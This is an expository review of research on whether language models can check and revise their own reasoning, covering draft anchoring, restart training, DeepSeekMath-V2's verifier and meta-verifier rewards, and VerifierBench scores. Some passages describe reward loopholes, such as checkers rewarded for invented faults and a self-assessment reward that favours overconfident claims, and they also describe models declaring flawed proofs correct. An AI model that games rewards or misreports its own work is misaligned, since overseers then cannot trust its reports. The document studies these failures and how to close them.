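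Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the draft is (2 + 3 − 1) × 4, which equals 16 instead of 24. The solution (2 + 3 + 1) × 4 is one change away, since only the minus sign differs, while 2 × 3 × 1 × 4 is two changes away. If the draft influences the model, the model should choose the nearer solution more often than it would without the draft.

The models stayed closer to the wrong draft when they could see it. The prompt had allowed them to reuse sound ideas, so Cheng and colleagues removed that permission from the prompt and repeated the test, and the gap remained.

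Staying close to a draft is not necessarily harmful, since the nearer solution in the example is also correct. When GPT-OSS-20B explicitly rejected the wrong draft, it solved 79.0% of the puzzles, compared with 78.5% of the same puzzles with no draft. Over all its runs with a wrong draft, it solved only 41.6%. Models' solutions generally stayed closer to the draft even after the models had rejected it, so the copying itself seems to have done GPT-OSS-20B little harm on this puzzle. Most of its loss came from runs in which it had not clearly rejected the draft. Qwen3-32B lost eight points even after rejecting the draft, falling from 78.3% to 70.3%.

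### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

To separate poor checking from the effect of the draft, Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. They also examined the runs without this label in which the model had rejected the draft on its own. Results differ widely between models on HMMT 2025, which has 21 problems and is the largest of the contest sets.

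| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |

Labelling the draft as wrong recovered most of Nemotron-32B's loss but less than a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label. On the general-knowledge questions, several models scored higher with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. These questions are multiple-choice, so the label rules out one option.

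The last column leaves out every run in which the check failed. A model is probably more likely to reject a wrong draft when it already understands the problem, and Cheng and colleagues warn that this selection favours high scores. So Nemotron's results in that column don't prove that seeing a mistake helped it. GPT-OSS-20B's result is stronger evidence, because it fell more than 20 points short of a fresh start despite the favourable selection.

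This is consistent with Kamoi and colleagues' finding that models can revise when they have reliable feedback. The label shows only that the final answer is wrong, while a failed program test often also shows what went wrong, which gives the model more information to use in its revision.

### The effect of the instruction to check

Another test by Cheng and colleagues complicates the result for GPT-OSS-20B. They kept the wrong draft but removed the instruction to check it. The prompt only told the model to write a correct solution if the draft was wrong and to polish the draft if it was right.

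| GPT-OSS-20B | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, not told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 41.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 46.6% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 30.1% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 42.3% |
| Science questions | 47.0% | 16.9% | 26.7% |
| Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

On the four contest sets, removing the instruction to check recovered between 57% and 84% of the loss. Most of this model's loss on contest mathematics therefore depends on being told to check. Huang and colleagues similarly suggested that a request for review can do harm by itself. Cheng and colleagues did not test the same instruction with a harmless text in place of the draft, which would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of the draft. They describe explicit checking as partly helpful, based on results from three other models.

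The instruction doesn't fully explain the lower scores with a draft. Removing it did not improve results on the Game of 24, and it raised Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 only from 41.3% to 43.8%, far below the 65.0% the model reached with no draft.

### Decline over repeated rounds

GPT-OSS-20B did work from its own drafts, both right and wrong, in the experiment where its accuracy fell from round to round while a vote over independent solutions improved. The single-draft tests help to explain the fall. In them, Cheng and colleagues also gave the model right drafts for the same problems. On AIME 2024, it then answered correctly 73.1% of the time, so in more than a quarter of its attempts it lost a right answer it had been given.

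This gives a repair rate *r* of 17.5% and a damage rate *d* of 26.9%. On these figures, the model fails Liu and colleagues' condition that repairs must be more likely than damage. If it started with its usual 51.9% of answers right, one revision would lower that to about 46%, and the long-run share, *r*/(*r* + *d*), would be 39%. The calculation is rough because it treats other models' drafts as GPT-OSS-20B's own, but the predicted decline matches the observed one.

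Other open-weight models have not declined in this way. Bilal and colleagues found that their four small models kept correcting wrong answers through four rounds of revision and changed relatively few right answers to wrong ones. Separate runs also kept producing varied answers, although a strong pull from the drafts might have made them more alike. Cheng and colleagues report the repeated loop only for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models with the greatest drag, so their result shows that a loop can make a model worse, but not how common this is.

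### Cleaning the draft

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of improving a wrong draft before the model used it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix any mistakes, then solves the problem in a new call with the rewritten draft in view. In the second, which takes three calls, the model plans an approach without seeing the draft, picks out the draft steps that fit the plan and seem correct, then solves the problem with only those steps in view. Neither method's final prompt includes the instruction to check.

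Rewriting, in which the models in effect revised a wrong draft twice with no separate check, worked surprisingly well on contest problems. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher after rewriting than with no draft on all four sets, including 80.0% against 66.3% on AIME 2024, and GPT-OSS-20B did so on three of the four. These results are much closer to what Liu and colleagues would predict than to what the sceptics would. On the science questions, however, rewriting left GPT-OSS-20B at 33.3%, well below the 47.0% it scored with no draft.

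Filtering did better there. With it, GPT-OSS-20B scored 43.7% and Qwen3-32B scored 58.4%, which was slightly above Qwen3-32B's score with no draft. Filtering was unreliable elsewhere. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B scored 39.1% after filtering and 70.6% with no draft.

Another option is to discard a wrong draft and start again, which takes one call instead of the two or three these methods need. Cleaning a draft is worthwhile if it works better than starting again, or if it preserves useful work from drafts that are right or nearly right. The published results cover only wrong drafts, so they don't show how much of a right draft cleaning preserves.

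### Training a restart

The second remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start again whenever it found a mistake. Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 examples for the model to imitate, half with right drafts and half with wrong ones. After each wrong draft, they put a check in which the model had correctly rejected it, a short passage saying that the problem needed fresh thought, and a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. After each right draft, they put a check that accepted it, then the draft's answer.

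| Problems | No draft, before training | Wrong draft: before → after | Right draft: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% → 20.7% | 73.6% → 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% → 19.2% | 70.3% → 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% → 27.8% | 76.8% → 49.1% |

The large gain on AIME 2024 comes from only ten problems, and the gains on the other three sets are between 2 and 7 points. The losses with right drafts are above 22 points on all four sets. After training, the model did about as well with a right draft as the original model did with no draft, so it had lost most of the benefit of being shown the answer. With a wrong draft, it still did much worse than when starting fresh.

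If the model revised its answers repeatedly, this training would usually lower its accuracy. By the formula *r*/(*r* + *d*), training raises the long-run share of right answers from 39% to 45% on AIME 2024 but lowers it by 5 to 13 points on the other three sets. The examples were meant to teach the model to keep right drafts, and the paper offers only tentative explanations for why it stopped doing so, such as excessive caution or too much effort spent checking.

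Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on the same problems, rewarding correct final answers and using the group-based method that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This training raised its scores with a wrong draft by only 1.9 to 5.0 points. The researchers suggest that the model does not learn from this reward what to do after it finds an error.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Both remedies left some drag, and Cheng and colleagues think this points to a "fundamental limitation of current attention-based architectures". Attention is the part of a language model that lets each new token draw on earlier ones in the context. A model can give a rejected draft less weight, but it cannot remove the draft from its context.

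One plausible mechanism for the pull is "contextual entrainment", a tendency to favour tokens merely because they have already appeared, which *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) discusses. This tendency is consistent with how induction heads, attention circuits that continue earlier patterns, work. Text related to the question has a stronger effect than random text, and a wrong draft is closely related to its question. Similarly, *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models acting as software agents often repeat an action they have just seen fail, and it attributes this to the exact record of the failed action.

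But all the models Cheng and colleagues compared use attention, and their results vary widely. On AIME 2025, Nemotron-7B rose from 67.8% with no draft to 83.1% after rejecting a wrong draft, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 43.3%. Attention can't explain that difference, because both models use it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training may explain it, perhaps because the Nemotron models learned from other models' reasoning. They also trace the tendency to rely on coherent text to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and say that a full solution may need changes to either the architecture or the training.

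Changes in training alone have already reduced the problem. The restart training more than doubled GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2024 score when it was given wrong drafts. Nam and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and their small models then did 43% to 60% better with misleading context than models trained without the mistakes.

Trimming the context can help without any training. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines long tasks in which models make more errors after seeing their earlier ones. Asking the models to verify their work did not fully solve this. Keeping only the latest few turns in the context improved results significantly, but this works only when later steps don't depend on the removed turns.

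The software that runs a model can hide a draft from it, even when the model cannot ignore the draft on its own. In a small test in *MoE-Context*, Navale (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B to look up values in files, with a failed attempt in its context. The model copied the old wrong value in 26 of 30 cases and answered correctly in 3. When Navale blocked attention to the failed attempt, the model copied the wrong value in 5 cases and answered correctly in 16. In those 5 cases, a one-line note about the attempt still contained the wrong value, and hiding the notes too stopped the copying. This was a simple lookup task for a very small model with its thinking mode off, but it shows that an attention-based system can be made to ignore a failed attempt.

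A program that calls the model separately for each revision can get the same result by leaving the draft out of the next prompt. But doing this every time would lose the benefit of correct drafts, which raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 by 21 points before the restart training. To drop only the wrong drafts, the program needs a checker that can distinguish them from correct ones.

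## The view that self-checking is missing because models were not trained for it

A third group of researchers blames poor self-checking on training that rewards final answers, like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, because the model earns nothing extra for judging its own work accurately. If they are right, developers can fix the problem by rewarding accurate checks, without a new architecture or dozens of rounds of revision.

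In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to training models with rewards for correct final answers. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, as in the pentagon problem, and still earn full reward. Also, many proofs have no final number to compare with an answer key. They add that models trained this way often declare proofs valid despite obvious flaws.

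The argument has a gap, because a final-answer reward can encourage checks in the chain of thought that turn wrong answers into right ones, but it cannot encourage an accurate verdict that leaves the answer unchanged. A model that cannot solve a problem gets no reward whether it reports failure or confidently presents a wrong answer. Yet a revision loop needs that report of failure as a signal to continue.

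### Rewarding answers or rewarding verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested this argument directly. They trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on maths problems. One copy was rewarded for right answers. The other judged its own solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and was rewarded only when its verdict matched the answer key. Both copies then judged solutions written by a different model.

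| Accuracy of verdicts | Before training | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The results for the two smaller models fit the argument well, but those for the 7B model do not, because training it on answers improved its verdicts almost as much as training it on verdicts did. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, so answer training may teach large models more about checking than the argument implies. None of the three models tested started as a reasoning model.

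The models trained only on checking also became good at solving. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the 7B model trained on checking averaged 38.4%, compared with 38.9% for the one trained on solving, and used about a quarter as many tokens. It did clearly worse on AIME 2025, scoring 11.7% against 18.1%.

*FABSVer* (2026) notes that most methods that teach checking train it together with solving. The schedule seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues mixed both tasks into every training step, the 7B model averaged 37.2%, lower than with answer training alone. When they alternated between blocks of solving and blocks of checking, it averaged 40.3%.

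### Errors that models correct only in a user's text

Models may already have some of the self-checking ability they seem to lack, but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake either in the user's message or at the end of an unfinished reply, which the model then continued as if it had written the mistake itself. The mistakes ranged from 1 + 1 = 3 to real errors in long solutions. If a model corrects a mistake in the user's message, it evidently knows enough to correct the same mistake in its own reply.

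Tsui's measure, the "blind spot", is one minus the ratio of a model's success rate when the mistake is its own to its success rate when the mistake is the user's. If a model reaches the right answer in 21% of cases when the mistake is its own and in 60% when it is the user's, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode off.

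Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the mistakes in its own text, and adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with thinking on.

Tsui traces the gap to fine-tuning data. In the ordinary datasets he examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. When he fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

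He also looked for the cause inside two models. He averaged the difference between their internal activations in the two versions of the test, then shifted the activations by that amount while a model was processing its own mistake. The models corrected themselves more often, and a shift computed on one set of problems also worked on the others. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

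These results apply less to reasoning models than the headline figure suggests. Tsui found that reasoning models have a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. He credits this partly to reinforcement learning on final answers, the training that Shao and colleagues find inadequate. In the loop of separate calls, the draft also arrives in the prompt, much like the user's text in Tsui's test, so a blind spot for the model's own reply cannot explain why a checker accepts a bad draft there.

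It is also uncertain how much self-checking ability models have but don't use. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that share, but the rest may have been beyond their ability.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to grade its own proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that writes proofs and also grades them. Shao and colleagues began with the grading. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

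The checker reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score. If *s* is the experts' score and *s*′ the checker's, the reward is

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that the reply has the required layout. For a proof that the experts scored 0, the checker earns 1 by giving 0, half by giving 0.5, and nothing by giving 1.

This reward has a loophole, because it does not depend on which faults the checker describes. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a number that could be zero. A checker that misses this error and flags a correct step instead still gets the full reward if it gives the proof the correct score of 0. Its feedback would be useless for revising the proof, because it would direct changes to a step that was already correct.

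Meta-verification closes the loophole. Experts graded a set of the checker's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. The meta-verifier assesses whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiply the checker's reward by the predicted grade, so an analysis graded 0 for an invented fault gets no reward even if its verdict is right.

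With the new reward, the average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned those quality grades, and the checker had been trained to raise them, so the improvement needs outside confirmation.

The next task was to train the proof writer. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one reply, it tended to claim success even where the separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

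*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*q*.

*s* is the checker's score for the proof, *s*′ is the writer's own score for it, and *q* is the meta-verification grade for the writer's self-assessment. As before, a reply in the wrong layout gets no reward. The table assumes *q* is 1 when the writer's score is right.

| Checker's score | Writer's own score | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
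|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A writer that produces a fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports the flaw and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. A final-answer reward does not make this distinction. The writer still has a strong incentive to look for a sound proof, because that earns far more than reporting a flaw.

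The formula can still reward some overconfidence. Suppose a proof is either sound or fatally flawed, and the model gives it a probability *p* of being sound. On average, the self-assessment scores 0.24*p* if the model claims success and 0.24(1 − *p*) if it reports failure, so claiming success scores higher whenever *p* is above one half. If *p* is 60%, the model does best by claiming full marks, and 40% of such claims would be false.

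As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labelling by experts became slow. Shao and colleagues replaced most of this work with repeated checks:

1. The checker writes many independent analyses of each proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model carries out several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, it receives 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the data.

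The method relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training it replaced the experts completely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a score of 1, which trains the checker to keep missing that flaw. In Moshkov and colleagues' IMO system, the checkers and separate graders overrated the same two failed proofs, which suggests that the danger is real.

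### Scores from the checker and scores from experts

Shao and colleagues tested refinement on 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist, from which the contest's problems come. They ran the model 32 separate times on each problem. In each run, the model wrote a proof, assessed it and tried again until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit on attempts. When they raised the limit from one attempt to eight, the average score of the final proofs rose substantially. The proof the model scored highest was usually much better than the average one.

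DeepSeek's own checker graded every proof behind that curve, by majority vote over 32 analyses of each. The proof-writing model had trained on this checker's scores, so some of the rise could come from proofs that suit the checker's weaknesses. Dang and colleagues found an extreme case of this in Huang and Yang's pipeline.

The contest results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded them. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level at both IMO 2025 and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO). It solved five of six problems at the IMO, for 83.3% of the points, and four of six at the CMO, with partial credit for a fifth, for 73.8%. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

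These results required a very large search. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each proof, a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then chose the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a new proof from every pair. This continued for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. This agreement with the experts suggests it had learned to assess itself, at least on these 24 problems. The contest scores don't isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward, because the model also had extensive training in writing proofs and a lot of computing time.

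### Training a checker one change at a time

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) test more cleanly whether training improves checking. They started with Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open 35-billion-parameter model, and about 2,000 expert annotations of undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs. The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, because the earliest mistake in a proof is often harmless.

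To set the reward, GPT-OSS-120B compared the checker's analysis with the expert's and gave it one of four grades. This is an easier form of meta-verification than DeepSeek's because the model can see the expert's analysis. The model agreed with human assessors in 96.7% of cases. Kong and colleagues then added improvements one by one and tested each version on 94 proofs not used in training.

| Version of the 35B checker | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
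|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More difficult proofs with expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| More sound proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight checks that must all agree | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the checker's reasons as well as its verdict helped it find more flaws, but raised balanced F1 by only 2.6 points. The largest gain, 12.7 points, came from adding repaired proofs to the training data. Most of the difficult proofs that experts had annotated were flawed, so training on more of them made the checker reject too many proofs. Kong and colleagues therefore had models repair about 1,200 of the flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and kept the repairs that strong models accepted.

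On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.9, so a much smaller model can outscore leading general models after training on this task. The smaller model was more than eight points ahead even without the eight-check rule.

With only 94 proofs, one or two verdicts can move the first two columns by several points, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The training data also included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the checker may have seen some of the test problems before. The experiment shows that developers can train an open model to check proofs, but because the proofs came from many models, it does not test how well the model checks its own proofs.

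### Accepting a proof only if every check agrees

In the final version, the checker reads each proof in eight independent calls, and the system accepts the proof only if all eight approve it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this rule in detail in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Only a few of the checks may find a subtle flaw, and a majority vote would then accept the flawed proof.

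If eight independent checks each have a 20% chance of spotting a certain flaw, a majority would spot it about 1% of the time, while at least one would spot it 83% of the time. In tests on 300 proofs of olympiad problems, Huang, Tang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly changed a checker's performance, but rejecting a proof if any check reported an error kept improving performance as they added checks.

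False alarms accumulate in the same way, as they do over the 16 checks in Moshkov and colleagues' system. The rule therefore needs a checker that is usually right when it reports an error, or one whose false alarms fall on the same few proofs every time.

The figures in Kong and colleagues' table suggest that the eight verdicts are far from independent and that the checker mostly repeats its verdict on a given proof. A single check accepted 81.4% of sound proofs, so eight independent checks would all accept a sound proof only about 19% of the time, but the actual checks did so 79.4% of the time. The share of flawed proofs that got through fell from 23% to 15%, whereas independent checks would have stopped practically all of them. The rule therefore lets through somewhat fewer flawed proofs but also rejects slightly more sound ones.

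Stronger models also give better reasons for rejecting a proof. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the benchmark listed as sound. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, and in another nine it had found a minor error. For the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. A rule that acts on every reported fault gives invented faults as much weight as real ones. DeepSeek's labelling method avoids this by counting only the faults that meta-verification confirms.

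### Teaching models to revise

A loop also needs a model that can use what a check finds. Before open-weight reasoning models appeared, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for a possible error in its answers to contest-style problems and rewrite them (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. The model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but made 30% of its right ones wrong.

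Fine-tuning on good examples did not help much. After fine-tuning on cases in which the model had corrected itself, accuracy still fell by 14.2 points on the second attempt. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers brought a gain of 1.8 points. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to keep right answers, it no longer changed any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

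They give two reasons why imitation fails. The examples contain the original model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. Imitation also teaches the model to play safe by giving the best answer it can at first and then hardly changing it. Cheng and colleagues' restart training also relied on imitation but failed differently, by making the model lose correct drafts.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, applies reinforcement learning to attempts the model makes during training. The first stage rewards a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. In mathematics, SCoRe turned the loss of 11.2 points between attempts into a gain of about 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. In coding, the improvement was 9.1 points.

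*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied similar ideas to open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models solve a problem, check their answer, and try again until they judge it correct. Each model first trained on a few thousand examples built from its own failed attempts. It learned to produce only the checks and the final correct solution in each example, so it did not learn to copy its mistakes.

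Ma and colleagues then compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded every solution and every verdict separately, and the other rewarded only the last answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Wrong answers that the model detects | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| With reward for each solution and verdict | 64.8% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
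| With reward for the last answer only | 70.1% | 13.6% | 1.0% |

The final-answer reward did better in all three columns, which counts against the claim that such rewards do not teach checking. This is probably because the answer in this format depends on the verdict. If the model approves a wrong solution, it stops and loses the reward. The separate rewards, however, produced more accurate verdicts overall and gave the weaker Qwen2-7B a higher repair rate.

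Checking contributed less to S2R's headline result. Imitation alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 81.6% on a standard set of 500 problems, but imitating the same number of ordinary long solutions from a reasoning model raised it to 80.2%.

### Checking programs by running them

A model that writes code can test its work. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model writes a program, invents test cases, runs the program on them and uses the results to revise it. The method is not intrinsic self-correction, but the model has to write the tests without help.

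During training, a revised program earns reward according to how many more of the official tests it passes than the previous version did. The tests the model invents earn reward if a known correct program passes them. Jin and colleagues do not count the reward for tests towards the program, because the model could then earn it by writing trivial programs that are easy to test. The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training.

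The best version, with 32 billion parameters, solved 36.9% of recent programming problems on its first attempt and 42.4% after up to 19 rounds, although it was trained with at most three. It fixed 10.56% of its wrong programs and broke 0.18% of its correct ones, whereas most revision loops in mathematics spoil a much larger share of correct answers.

Most of the gain seems to come from running the code in a loop, and little from the special reward for checking. A different 32B model scored 33.9% when trained without the loop, 37.5% with the loop and a reward only for the final program, and 38.0% with the loop and separate rewards for each round.

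### Training without outside labels

All these methods rely on an answer key, a correct program or an expert at some stage. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked how far a model can improve using only its own judgement. In their puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out which from the people's statements. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one many times. The researchers then trained it to favour the solutions it had usually approved over those it had usually rejected.

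Google's Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training and 40.7% after one round of this training. Repeating the process raised the score to 44.1%, and moving from easy puzzles to harder ones raised it to 44.8%. Training from easy to hard reached 53.3% when the labels came from the true solutions.

A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, needed less help. In the best version, it criticised and revised its solutions, then trained on cases in which a revision had turned a solution it rejected into one it accepted. This raised its score from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with true labels. The remaining gap may be larger than these scores suggest, because further rounds with true labels had helped the 4B model considerably. The 1B model gained nothing from training on its own judgements.

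Qi and colleagues think that training a model on its own labels mostly makes it more consistent at what it can already do. After such training, single attempts were more often right, but the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts hardly changed. The training would still be useful in a loop, where a model that sometimes finds the right answer needs to recognise it, but it would not help with problems the model never solves.

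### Whether the gains carry over to other subjects

The habit of self-correction seems to transfer between subjects, so these methods may be useful beyond mathematics and code, which are unusually easy to grade. Over 98% of the examples Tsui used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B came from outside mathematics, yet the model's blind spot for mathematical errors shrank by about three-quarters. The models he tested had also shown a blind spot of 62.8% on tasks such as logic and keeping track of objects, so the problem is not confined to mathematics.

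Finding errors transfers less well. Ma and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had learned to check its work only in mathematics, on multi-step general-knowledge questions and a set of logic problems.

| Measure | General knowledge: imitation → with reinforcement learning | Logic: imitation → with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the model detects | 75.2% → 72.2% | 32.4% → 29.0% |
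| Repair rate | 19.2% → 25.0% | 6.3% → 7.3% |
| Damage rate | 2.5% → 1.9% | 5.5% → 4.1% |

Reinforcement learning in mathematics made the model better at correcting wrong answers and at leaving right ones alone, but the model detected slightly fewer errors in both subjects. It missed about seven in ten wrong answers on the logic problems. Ma and colleagues conclude that a model may need direct training in a subject to detect errors there.

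A model's own labels do not replace that training well when answers are hard to grade. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on its own judgements of a broader set of problems, including proofs and science questions. The changes in its scores on four mathematics tests ranged from −0.2 to 2.9 points, compared with nearly 10 points on the puzzles after one round.

A checker can be trained without an answer key, however. DeepSeek trained one on proofs, which have no such key, using expert scores and a written standard. The same approach could work for legal arguments or medical reports if experts agreed closely enough on what counts as a fault. Each field would need new labels, and even in mathematics, Kong and colleagues needed about 2,000 expert annotations to train one checker.

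## Can the models tell a flawed solution from a sound one?

General-purpose models accept many flawed proofs, and so do some models that write good proofs. Much of the evidence comes from VerifierBench, a test that Kong and colleagues released in July 2026 along with their specially trained checker. The test contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians read every proof to the end and recorded a verdict, the first fatal error and any smaller errors before it.

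### How VerifierBench scores a checker

The model under test sees the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It writes an assessment and a list of errors, and an empty list counts as acceptance. Kong and colleagues score the verdict alone, then the verdict and the reasons together. For the second score, GPT-OSS-120B grades the model's analysis against the expert's, as it did when they trained their checker. A model that accepts a flawed proof gets no credit. If it rejects the proof, it gets full credit for finding every relevant error without raising a serious false alarm, 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing a smaller one, and 0.5 if its reasons largely miss the point.

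One proof in the set tries to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest. But it never shows that a shortest curve exists, which is a fatal error. The same kind of reasoning would make 1 the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square, so only 1 could be the largest. The proof also mixes up two sign conventions, a minor slip. A model that reports only this slip correctly judges the proof flawed but earns half credit.

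| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Flawed proofs rejected, reasons scored | Balanced F1, reasons scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

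GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.8 each accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs, and even the strictest of the 11 models tested accepted about a quarter. Scoring the models' reasons as well as their verdicts lowered the average rejection score by 12.3 points, so some correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, because Kong and colleagues had one model check each candidate proof several times and dropped those that were trivial to judge. They also count a proof as flawed even if it contains only a minor slip, so some of the flawed proofs that models accepted may be essentially right. GPT-OSS-120B and Intern-S2-Preview-35B have identical verdict-only figures in all three columns, which may be a copying error. But if GPT-OSS-120B's rejections earned partial credit at about the same rate as other models' did, its score with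 reasons implies that it rejected 35% to 44% of flawed proofs, which would not change the conclusion.

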